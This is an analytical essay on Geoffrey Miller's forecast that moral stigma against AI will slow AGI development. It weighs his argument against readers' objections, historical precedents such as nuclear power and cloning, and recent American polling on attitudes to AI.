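# Geoffrey Miller's forecast that a moral backlash will slow AGI

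## What Miller predicted in 2023 and how the argument works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. It differs from narrow AI, which developers build for a limited task such as driving a car or generating images. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and researchers publish forecasts, or timelines, of when it will arrive. In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that most of these forecasts left out the public's reaction. He predicted that ordinary people would come to see AI research as evil, and that the field would then lose much of the talent, money, business support and legal freedom it needs.

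Miller is a professor at the University of New Mexico, best known for *The Mating Mind*, a book on sexual selection in human evolution. His essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and often worry about AI. He wrote it for a contest, whose terms determine much of what the forecast means.

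The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, invited essays on either of two questions. Miller chose the first, on the probability that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043. To count as AGI, a system had to be quick and cheap to train for nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, and do them for roughly what a human costs or less. Schukraft and Favaloro acknowledged that the concept is hard to define and welcomed essays on related concepts.

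A panel of the foundation's employees judged the entries, mostly on whether an essay changed their minds. The panelists' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, according to the contest rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023). In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) named six winners from 135 submissions, and Miller's essay was not among them. The result is weak evidence about the quality of his argument, since Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different essays.

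### Difficulty and resources

The timing of AGI depends on how hard the technical problem is and how much talent, funding, hardware, software and training data people devote to it. Miller says most forecasters treat the difficulty as uncertain but assume that the resources will keep growing. He thinks that assumption is wrong, because the people who supply those resources respond to moral pressure.

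He presents this as largely separate from whether AGI is possible and whether anyone can align it, meaning get it to pursue the goals its makers intend. That's mostly right, so someone who thinks AGI is dangerous and someone who thinks it is harmless could both accept the argument. But the argument does depend partly on how hard AGI is to build. If AGI turned out to be cheap and easy, a small team could build it with whatever money and chips it still had after a backlash. The argument is strongest if AGI needs enormous, visible, continuing investment.

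### From fear to stigma

Miller uses "moral backlash" to mean a broad, non-violent movement that stigmatizes AI researchers, AI companies and their funders. Stigmatization is stronger than disapproval because the public treats an activity as evil and shuns the people who do it as tainted. Miller compares their standing to that of a convicted sex offender or an arms dealer.

Miller's psychological premise is that people tend to view harmful things as evil, and that treating them as evil limits the damage they do. He thinks this tendency evolved, genetically and culturally, because it helped groups enforce norms and coordinate against threats. Psychologists call part of this process moralization. *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, following the psychologist Paul Rozin, defines it as the conversion of preferences into moral values. A person who moralizes smoking no longer just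 dislikes the smell but thinks the smoker is doing something wrong. According to *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, moralized attitudes feel objectively true, provoke outrage and a desire to punish, and resist change. The same paper argues that perceived harm drives moralization across many health issues. This is close to Miller's premise and decent support for it, but applying research on health to a technology that many people find useful takes a further step.

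Someone who opposes AI because it might take their job could change their mind if the job turned out to be safe, but someone who thinks AI is wrong probably won't. Psychologists use the term consequence insensitivity for opposing something even on the assumption that it is safe and beneficial, and they treat it as a sign of moral conviction. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applies roughly this test to people who oppose AI. Miller doesn't use the term, but his argument depends on this kind of opposition, because AI companies will always have benefits to offer, and a movement that weighed harms against benefits might give up its opposition in exchange for them.

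Miller argues that the movement could build on a latent fear of AI that already exists. Novelists and film-makers have portrayed the dangers of artificial minds since *Frankenstein* in 1818, and most people in developed countries know *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *Black Mirror*. Turning this fear into moral outrage would take a trigger, an event or harm that connects it to something real. Miller develops three such triggers at length.

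**Unemployment.** Miller expected job losses to grow as AI gets closer to AGI. He doubted that new jobs would make up for them, because AI systems would probably learn the new jobs faster than people could retrain. Since language models were improving faster than robots, he expected office workers such as lawyers, accountants, journalists, teachers and software engineers to lose their jobs before manual workers. They would be strong opponents of AI because they are educated, politically engaged and quick to pick up new moral stigmas through social media. Once out of work, they would have time to organize, and some would have savings to live on. Those with children would also be fighting for their children's prospects. Unemployment is the only trigger Miller dates separately. He expected it to provoke a backlash probably 5 to 20 years from the time of writing, between 2028 and 2043.

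**Sex.** Unconventional sexual practices have drawn moral condemnation across cultures and periods, and Miller expected developers to apply AI to sex early, as they have with other information technologies. His examples include erotic chatbots that imitate a user's neighbour or ex-lover, deepfake pornography (fabricated images or video of real people), and sex robots with children's bodies. He predicted that the public would come to see such products as digital sex slaves and their makers as slave traders. This trigger suits his argument partly because it could produce a broad coalition, with Christian conservatives and feminists both furious for their own reasons. Deepfakes of politicians, billionaires and journalists would also anger people with the power to act, and news outlets would have a strong commercial incentive to play up the outrage.

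Miller worried less about violence caused by careless engineers than about violence by people who would misuse or hack AI systems. Terrorists might modify drones for mass shootings, a hacker might crash self-driving cars into one another on a highway, and stalkers might use AI to track victims. Miller expected the industry to disown every such case, but he thought the public might still notice that in all of them AI let people commit targeted violence at a distance in time and space, at less risk to themselves.

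He adds other harms, such as AI propaganda, newly designed addictive drugs, and advertising that drives people into debt. He argues that the possible scandals are nearly endless, and that each one gives the press and the public another reason to condemn AI.

Nearly everything on this list is a harm from narrow AI. That focus makes sense because narrow AI already existed and could do its damage well before 2043, but it doesn't explain why anger at a deepfake website would extend to a laboratory trying to build AGI. Miller argues that this would happen through moral contagion, in which disgust spreads to whatever is in, around or near the thing that provoked it. The public therefore will not carefully distinguish one kind of AI from another, or a company that does something vile from the company that sold it the software. The whole argument depends on this step, because if people did make those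 distinctions, they could ban the sex robots and leave AGI research alone.

### The four chokepoints

In this argument, a chokepoint is a resource that AI development needs and a backlash could restrict. Miller describes four: talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission.

Talent comes first because it is the most personal. Miller expects that if the public saw AI researchers as mad scientists gambling with everyone's lives, the job would lose its prestige and the stigma would reach their private lives. Parents would disown them, spouses would divorce them, and nobody would want to date them. He thinks most of them might leave, since their skills qualify them for other well-paid work, such as cybersecurity or gaming. Researchers in behaviour genetics, intelligence research and his own field of evolutionary psychology have learned to tolerate stigma over decades, he argues, while AI researchers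 are used to being admired. But the comparison could also count against his forecast, because those fields still have researchers, so stigma evidently selects for stubborn people as well as driving others out.

Miller argues that stigma could also reduce funding for AI. Many investors already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and many use ESG criteria, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. A stigma against AI could disqualify companies under those criteria. Miller also doubts that family offices, the firms that manage rich families' wealth across generations, would back a technology that might kill those families' grandchildren. The stigma could also spread to large corporations that work with AI companies. Suppose the public comes to regard OpenAI as evil. Microsoft, its big partner, would share the stigma, and some investors would sell Microsoft shares.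 The falling price would lead others to sell and hedge funds to bet on further falls. Eventually Microsoft would have to get rid of the AI business or watch its share price sink until new owners took over and got rid of it. Miller grants that a few contrarians would buy the cheap shares, but he warns that they could lose heavily if the stigma lasted. He doesn't say how large the profits from AI would have to be before ordinary investors accepted the stigma.

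The backlash would reach suppliers next. Miller calls this "ethical back-propagation", a play on the algorithm used to train neural networks, because blame passes back along the supply chain to everyone who helps. Chipmakers, cloud providers, banks, lawyers, accountants, recruiters, caterers and janitors might all refuse the business. Researchers could have trouble renting a flat or finding a daycare centre, and even their priest or rabbi might shun them. Losing a chipmaker would hurt an AI company far more than losing a caterer, since it can't train a large model without chips, but the essay doesn't rank suppliers by how much their departure would hurt or how likely they are to leave.

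The last chokepoint is law, which Miller considers less important than people who want to slow AI usually do. He thinks regulation alone would delay AI only weakly, because bad actors would always have a motive to evade it. He also doubts that legislators can agree on strict laws unless the public already condemns what they want to restrict, and he cites the bans on chemical weapons and human cloning as cases where revulsion came first. Similarly, he thinks an international agreement to halt AGI research is feasible if people in both the United States and China find the research abhorrent, and probably impossible otherwise.

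Stigma also helps with enforcement. A government that wanted to stop AGI research without public support might need to monitor every computer. If most people thought the research was evil, they would watch their colleagues and neighbours and report what they saw. Prosecutors might not need new statutes, since they could try using existing laws against reckless endangerment. Agencies such as the FBI, which are always looking for threats that justify a larger budget, would have public support for pursuing this one.

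Miller's argument requires the backlash to stay peaceful. He says explicitly that he is not predicting a Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He reasons that activists get their power from looking morally superior to the people they condemn, and that they would lose it by turning violent. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that the aim would be "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone attacks a researcher. It is hard to see how anyone could control that amount, because a movement that persuades millions of people that a small group is threatening their children's lives can't easily decide how each of them will react.

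### What the essay leaves open

Miller entered the essay in a forecasting contest that asked how likely AGI was by 2043, but he gives no probability for this. He calls the likelihood of a backlash strong enough to slow AGI "fairly high", without a number. In the essay he declines to say whether a backlash would be good, but soon afterwards he told a reader that he would probably end up arguing for one, and he later campaigned for it.

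The closest Miller comes to a numerical forecast is a poll he had run earlier on Twitter, asking followers how likely a strong, organized backlash against AI was within 20 years. It drew 1,203 votes. Of the 1,106 people who chose one of the likelihood options, about 69% put the chance above 20%, which was much higher than Miller had expected. He warned against taking this seriously as a measure of public opinion. Only about 1% of his 124,000 followers had voted, and he described most of his followers as male, college-educated and "somewhat ornery", with politics running from libertarian and conservative through centrist to slightly left. The 69% also includes voters who thought a backlash had only one chance in four. In a companion poll with 731 votes, attitudes towards AI researchers were mixed but slightly positive, so even this audience was far from attaching the stigma that the essay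 describes.

The meaning of "slow down" is also unclear. Miller measures delay against what the contest's judges expected, but their expectations differed by a factor of more than four. A backlash might delay AGI from 2032 to 2036. Miller's title would then be correct, but the answer to the contest's question would be the same, because AGI would still arrive before 2043. Miller writes that the movement only has to arise within the next 20 years, but one that arose in 2041 would have very little time to affect the outcome. The late end of his own range for an unemployment backlash is too late to support his argument.

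It's useful, then, to split the forecast into three claims:

1. A moral backlash against AI forms.
2. The backlash reaches the resources that AI development needs.
3. AGI comes later as a result.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. People could come to hate AI while investors keep funding it. Even if investors pulled back, AGI could still arrive on schedule if researchers found cheaper methods.

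A little probability theory makes the dependence clear. Let B stand for a strong backlash, let AGI stand for its arrival by 2043, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

P(AGI) = P(B) × P(AGI | B) + P(not B) × P(AGI | not B)

The figures here are illustrative, not Miller's. Suppose the probability of a strong backlash, P(B), is 0.5, and the chance of AGI by 2043 is 0.9 without a backlash and 0.4 with one. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. If the backlash is equally likely but weak, so that the chance of AGI given a backlash is 0.85, the overall chance rises to 0.875, just below the 0.9 chance without a backlash.

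The possibility of a backlash lowers the chance of AGI by P(B) multiplied by the difference between the chance of AGI without a backlash and the chance with one. That is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points, in the first case and 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 points, in the second. Because the two factors are multiplied, the effect of a backlash matters as much as its likelihood, and Miller's evidence about triggers mostly concerns the likelihood.

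P(AGI | B) depends on the second claim. Suppose that only one strong backlash in ten would cut off resources, lowering the chance of AGI to 0.4, and that the other nine would leave it at 0.9. Then P(AGI | B) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85, the same as in the feeble case. So even if Miller is right that the public will turn on AI and right about what closing the chokepoints would do, his forecast would fail if public anger seldom closed them.

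## Why critics doubted that stigma would slow AI, and what the precedents show

Miller also posted his essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many readers worry about AI, and he argued with readers there and on the EA Forum. Several of his critics could easily imagine the public getting angry but doubted that this would stop anyone from building AGI.

### Objections from Miller's readers

One EA Forum reader thought the backlash Miller described was extremely unlikely, even if its supporters put all their resources into it. The reader argued that AI is such a broad category that people would blame the developers of sex chatbots or killer robots, and respectable AI companies would join in condemning them. A LessWrong reader added that Miller's reasoning about sex would also have predicted bans on the internet and video games. Both objections dispute moral contagion, the step in which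 public anger spreads from a deepfake website to an AGI laboratory. The internet is a fair test of that step because it is also a general-purpose technology with plenty of disgusting uses, and people kept using it while condemning particular sites.

The same LessWrong reader thought Miller had left out the most important part of the problem, which was the immense payoff. He compared AGI to a nuclear weapon that spits out gold until it gets too large. Every company has a reason to make its system slightly better, because even a small improvement in how well it reads text is worth money in almost every industry. Miller replied that narrow AI has clear benefits but the upside of AGI is speculative and "faith-based". He also argued that stigma changes what people believe about benefits, so a public that thought AGI was evil wouldn't believe in its upside. This is plausible for the public but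 much less so for investors. The companies trying to build AGI also sell AI products, and the revenue gives investors evidence of the benefits.

One reader also pointed out that AI research is easier to conceal. Nuclear power and genetic engineering require controlled materials, human subjects or high-security laboratories, while people can do AI research in private without breaking any rules. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because the largest AI models now need data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. The owners of these centres need planning permission, grid connections and huge numbers of specialized chips, and anyone can find the buildings on satellite images. It's still easy to hide what happens inside, since the images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Researchers can also look for better algorithms on much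 smaller machines.

*Risk of AI deceleration*, an EA Forum post written after an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, predicts that governments would ignore their own bans, so AI research would continue in secret under the richest and historically most harmful organizations on Earth. Private researchers would be limited to whatever fits in a wealthy person's basement. But the author grants that this might slow AI down, and Miller's forecast requires only a slowdown.

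Another LessWrong reader predicted that at least one country would come to see AGI as necessary for national security. Miller replied that the United States was the only significant player, so American companies could end the race by stopping. That answer became less plausible in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones.

Miller had a better answer by September 2025, when he gave a speech to American conservatives about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all humans put together. He posted the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. He argued that China and the United States are racing off a cliff, and that once both understood this, neither would be tempted to break a ban.

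A simple game shows when he would be right. Suppose that each of two countries decides whether to build ASI. A country that builds alone and survives gains 10, and the other loses 10. If both build and survive, neither gains anything. If anyone builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs each country 20. (The numbers are illustrative.) Building alone is then worth:

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

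This is negative if p is above one third, so a country that trusted its rival to stop would want to stop as well. But if the rival is building, staying out is worth −10 − 10p and joining in is worth −20p, which is better for any p below 1. So even two frightened governments would keep racing unless each could check that the other had stopped. An official who puts the risk at 10% would expect to gain 7 by building alone, and would be tempted to cheat. Miller puts the risk above 50%, so it's not surprising that he finds a ban stable, but he would first have to persuade the two governments of something like his estimate.

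A LessWrong reader called Max agreed that ordinary people would probably react more loudly to extinction risk than effective altruists do. But he strongly predicted that their outrage wouldn't lead to measures drastic, well-aimed and coordinated enough to matter, partly because it would start with misuses of narrow AI, and he thought most of the danger lay elsewhere. Miller replied that whether a backlash can slow AI is "the Big Question". He thought it could, but he wasn't very confident, and he didn't know whether moral instincts that evolved in small groups could work across billions of people. He thought a few million influential and committed people might be enough, since they would far outnumber the AI industry.

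Whether the backlash targets the right dangers matters less for Miller's forecast than for Max's worry about safety. A town that blocks a data centre over its water use slows AGI as much as one that blocks it for fear of extinction. But a ban on sexual deepfakes would hardly slow AGI.

The objection I find hardest to answer on Miller's behalf is about timing.

In the EA Forum thread under Miller's essay, a reader feared that people would realize AGI was going to take their jobs only shortly before it could. Once it could, going on strike would be useless. Miller took part in the thread but didn't answer this point. It's a serious problem for his forecast because he expects job losses to grow as AI approaches AGI, so the backlash might peak when there was little left to slow down.

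### What happened to other stigmatized technologies

Countries and companies sometimes give up valuable technologies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that their developers delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. The relevance of these cases to Miller's forecast depends on whether moral stigma caused the restraint and whether AI resembles them.

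**Chemical weapons.** Miller says that the horrors of mustard gas in the First World War made international bans fairly easy, but governments didn't agree on a full ban until 1993. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Between the two agreements, German chemists discovered nerve agents, the Cold War powers built up large stockpiles, and Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. Revulsion probably discouraged use, but so did fear of retaliation and the weapons' practical limits, since gas drifts with the wind and works poorly against troops with masks. The precedent is discouraging for AI because the stigma restrained use much more than development, and Miller's forecast depends on restraining development.

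**Human cloning.** After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Miller credits the stigma. But cloning was also unreliable and not very useful. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned eggs, and infertile couples already had IVF. Scientists went on to clone monkeys, and human embryos for stem cells. The LessWrong reader who raised the payoff objection thought cloning was the closest precedent to AI, though not a very close one, because its gains are uncertain and the technique is much more specialized than computing.

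When a reader asked for other examples, Miller mainly cited behaviour genetics, along with evolutionary psychology and intelligence research. He said left-wing activists had deterred students, cut off government funding and kept researchers out of leading journals. Some evidence supports this. In 1992 the US National Institutes of Health froze funding for a conference on genetics and crime after protests, and the conference took place three years later. Miller also draws on his own experience in Shapira's *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, an interview for the podcast "Doom Debates", where he says that evolutionary psychology is highly stigmatized and has very few jobs worldwide.

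Yet behaviour genetics grew enormously once DNA data became cheap. A 2018 study of genes and education drew on 1.1 million people, and a 2022 study on about 3 million. The stigma fell mostly on particular questions, such as race and intelligence. Links to eugenics and unreliable early findings also held the field back. Miller tells Shapira that he has taken no federal research money in 30 years, and that good behavioural science doesn't need much money. Unlike such a cheap field, AGI research can't survive without much outside funding. That supports Miller's case, but AGI research also has rich backers who expect a return.

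Nuclear power, which Miller's critics suggested, is probably his best precedent. Fear of accidents, radiation and waste helped to stop construction in several countries, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but France and China kept building. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, from the research group AI Impacts, estimates that some countries gave up value worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, and puts the loss down to political decisions. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the essential destruction of the American industry to onerous regulation. Economics also mattered, as American utilities had cancelled many orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 because costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

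As one of Miller's readers noted, hardly anyone shuns nuclear scientists. Opponents slowed nuclear power through politics and regulation, without personally disgracing the scientists. Miller may therefore be wrong that stigma is more powerful than law.

**Genetic engineering.** In 1974 biologists called a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They replaced the pause with safety guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year, and by 1982 Americans could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Opposition to modified crops lasted much longer. European farmers still grow few of them, while farmers in North and South America plant them on a large scale. Europeans could do without them because they had conventional crops. Miller had cited the movements against modified food and vaccines as models in *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*,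 the post about his Twitter poll. One reader replied that these movements were interesting mostly for the ways they had failed.

Another AI Impacts case, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming), answers the payoff objection better than any of these. AI Impacts values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and says opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited even the necessary experiments. So a huge payoff doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. But the benefits of a cooler planet would go to everyone and no company could collect them as revenue, whereas AI companies can charge for what they make.

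**Pornography.** In the discussion of *Risk of AI deceleration*, a participant called Micah argued that slowing AI would take a stigma as strong and nearly universal as the one against incest. He said weaker stigma does little when there is money to be made, and cited pornography as proof. Miller replied that a pornographic film needs a few people, a few thousand dollars of equipment and a rented property for a day, while an AI company needs skilled teams, cloud computing and tens of millions of dollars, so a backlash could stop it at more points. Micah answered that Pornhub, a large company in a stigmatized industry, was already big enough to build AGI. Miller pointed out that Pornhub mostly distributes other people's videos.

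Miller made the stronger argument in this exchange, and it is stronger still because his estimate of the cost now looks far too low. But a chokepoint only helps if the people who control it want to close it, and the firms that sell chips and cloud computing to AI developers are among those with the most to lose from a backlash.

The table compares these cases with frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general systems.

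| Case | Payoff to whoever goes ahead | Ease of concealment | Substitutes | Scarce equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Low for well-armed states | Fairly easy | Conventional weapons | Little |
| Human cloning | Low and uncertain | Moderate, until a birth | IVF, adoption | Some |
| Behaviour genetics | Mainly scientific | Easy on a small scale | Other social science | Little, apart from DNA databases |
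| Nuclear power | High | Very hard | Coal, gas, renewables | A great deal |
| Modified crops | High for seed companies | Hard once planted | Conventional crops | Some |
| Pornography | High, across many producers | Easy | Few | Almost none |
| Frontier AI | Potentially higher than all of these | Hard for data centres, easy for algorithms | Narrow AI, for some uses | A great deal |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in its equipment and visibility, which supports Miller's forecast. It differs in its payoff and substitutes. A country that closed its reactors could generate electricity from gas instead, but a government that gave up AGI might fear losing a war. Narrow AI could replace some of what AGI would do, and restraint would be much easier if people thought narrow AI was good enough.

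Timing might also help Miller's case. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop the spread of something whose designs already exist. Still, the precedents support a more modest forecast than his. Public opposition can hold back an expensive, visible technology for decades in some countries, especially if they have an alternative. None of these cases shows personal stigma driving workers out of a highly profitable industry worldwide.

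### From forecasting a backlash to campaigning for one

In 2023 Miller said he was developing a series of essays on stigma as a deliberate strategy. None appears in the list of his EA Forum posts up to March 2026. He made the case in speeches, interviews and comments instead.

The 2025 National Conservatism Conference in Washington had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many staff from the Trump administration. Miller told them that ASI would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He asked for strict regulation, treaties and "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI". He said they should treat its developers as traitors to the nation and threats to their children. He also told Shapira that the rush to build ASI was "absolutely foolish and reckless and frankly evil", and put the chance of doom at 50%.

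On LessWrong the same year, he urged people who worry about AI to condemn the leaders, employees, investors and defenders of the AGI industry by name. He argued that people judge other people, not abstract risks, and that a parent who said someone was endangering their children but refused to denounce that person wouldn't sound serious. Once the developers had suffered enough shame and ostracism, he would offer them a way back if they left, blew the whistle and joined the opposition.

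Many of the people who objected shared Miller's fear of AI. One quoted a story from the Talmud in which Berurya tells her husband, Rabbi Meir, to pray for an end to sins rather than to sinners. This reader was happy to tell a researcher that their work was evil, but thought calling the researcher evil would end the conversation and make it harder for the researcher to gradually change their mind. Another, Ben, worried about what he would owe someone he had wrongly helped to ostracize. Miller replied that AI safety advocates had tried respectful conversation for a decade, and that the companies had only sped up. He also thought people who ignore their ethical doubts for enormous salaries are individually to blame.

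Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted strong social consequences for people responsible for building AGI, but not for everyone "associated with" it. The second group might include engineers who work on self-driving cars, and even people trying to stop AGI. Miller largely agreed, and said he had no problem with narrow AI. He advises a matchmaking company that uses it. This position makes his campaign fairer but somewhat weakens his original argument. In 2023 he expected the stigma to spread because the public wouldn't make careful distinctions, but now he was asking the public to distinguish people building AGI from others associated with it.

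A reader called Knight doubted that a minority could stigmatize anyone. He argued that disapproval deters people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, but that militant vegans elsewhere mainly damage their own reputation. He added that the public takes AI risk seriously partly because AI scientists and company leaders have warned about it, so attacking them could deprive the movement of its most credible witnesses. Miller answered that most people were already worried and just didn't know they were in the majority.

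Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong user, had expected to like Miller's speech to conservatives but found it partisan. Miller had said that AI risk shouldn't be a partisan issue, and then told his audience that their "political enemies" were building ASI. Sotala asked what would stop liberals from supporting AI because conservatives hated it. Miller said he would use different arguments for different audiences, such as inequality for liberals. That could work in private meetings, but the speech is public, so liberals can read it too. In the discussion of his earlier poll, Miller had written that he had trouble imagining a future in which AI did not become polarized. If he was right, only half the country might stigmatize AI, and AI researchers could still find friends, partners and landlords in the other half.

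An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the intended targets, also replied that the tactic probably wouldn't work and that it made them less willing to talk to the people using it. The thread had turned to Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, and the researcher, who had lost much of their extended family in it, found the comparison abhorrent. They compared the strategy to that of the animal rights group PETA, which they didn't think was very effective either. This is one person's account, and people rarely admit that social pressure would work on them. It also doesn't cover students who might quietly choose another career. But it suggests that stigma can make people already in the industry more defensive.

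A user called Matrice argued that ostracism might not hurt AI developers much, because their friends are mostly other AI developers and technology enthusiasts. Matrice proposed boycotting the big technology companies instead. Miller thought this was impractical, because hundreds of millions of people won't suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. He's probably right, but the concession is awkward for him, because if people won't change their email provider to stop something they consider evil, it's hard to see why a chipmaker would turn away its best customers.

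## Has the public turned against AI on moral grounds?

There is strong evidence that Americans dislike AI, but much less that they condemn it morally, and most of that evidence suggests that only a minority do. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI worries them or does more harm than good, but hardly ever whether it is morally wrong. The difference matters for Miller's forecast because someone can think AI is bad for the country without thinking that the people who build it are evil.

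### Worry and dislike

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked U.S. adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited. By June 2026, the figures were 52% and 9%, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), based on answers from 3,488 adults.

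Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Miller published his essay the following May, in the middle of the rise.

Although the total stayed flat, the concerned share of adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

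In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good also hasn't risen steadily. It was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The rise over the last year may be real, since Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

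The percentages depend heavily on the wording. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random rather than letting anyone sign up. Many people take a middle answer if the pollster offers one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The table gives four of these surveys, including the one Ipsos ran for ABC and *The Washington Post*, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

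| Source | Dates in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | June 22–28; 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | May 4–11; 3,270 | Harm or good overall | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News | October 9–13; 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

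In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. But 50% said it was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad. Many people evidently object to AI on behalf of others, which is closer to a moral objection than a complaint about their own lives. The 50% figure also means that about half the country would lose something it values if the backlash succeeded.

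Most Americans also want AI to slow down. In an October poll by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result from February, when 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. These results are useful to anyone campaigning for a pause, but people can think AI is moving too fast without thinking it is immoral.

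Fear of extinction is harder to measure. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an ABC poll a month later, 33% said there was a high risk of this. The first figure includes anyone who finds the possibility troubling, so the second is a better guide to how many people think they are in serious danger.

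Americans have also been using AI more while coming to like it less. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in under a year. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never use it in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. People do keep using things they think are harmful, such as cars when they worry about the climate. But the backlash Miller describes requires people to shun AI developers, and it would be odd for them to shun someone for building a tool they use themselves.

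### Parties and countries

Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, but the parties were level by 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2026.

The gap between the parties is wider on more strongly worded questions. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's respondents sign themselves up, so the exact figures are less reliable, but ABC's random sample shows a similar pattern, with 63% of Democrats calling AI bad for society and Republicans leaning slightly towards calling it good.

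Miller expected AI to become polarized, and this looks like the beginning. The split is awkward for him because he took his campaign to conservatives in 2025, and they are now the side less hostile to AI. But nearly half of Republicans think AI is bad for society, so a bipartisan movement remains possible.

A global backlash would be much harder to build. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft, in which negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta, and a Gallup scientist told Gault that this worry appeared to be a uniquely Western phenomenon. Worry confined mostly to rich Western countries wouldn't produce the shared American and Chinese revulsion that Miller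 thought an international halt needed.

### Evidence of moral condemnation

*Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports a survey in which the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults in early 2025 to rate how moral AI is, from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral). The largest group, 39%, chose the midpoint, while 36% chose the immoral side and 25% the moral side. Only 8% chose "extremely immoral", the answer closest to calling AI evil.

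The result needs some caution, partly because the sample wasn't purely random. Verasight recruited some people at random by post and text message but found others through online targeting. The question is also ambiguous, since one person might take it to be about whether it is right to build AI, and another about whether chatbots behave well. And the survey came before the souring of public opinion that Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded in 2026.

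*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of four psychological studies, provides the best evidence. The first study measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about genetically modified food and vaccines, and the paper links surges in moral language to launches such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Journalists were therefore using moral language about AI early on, though their readers may not have shared the sentiment.

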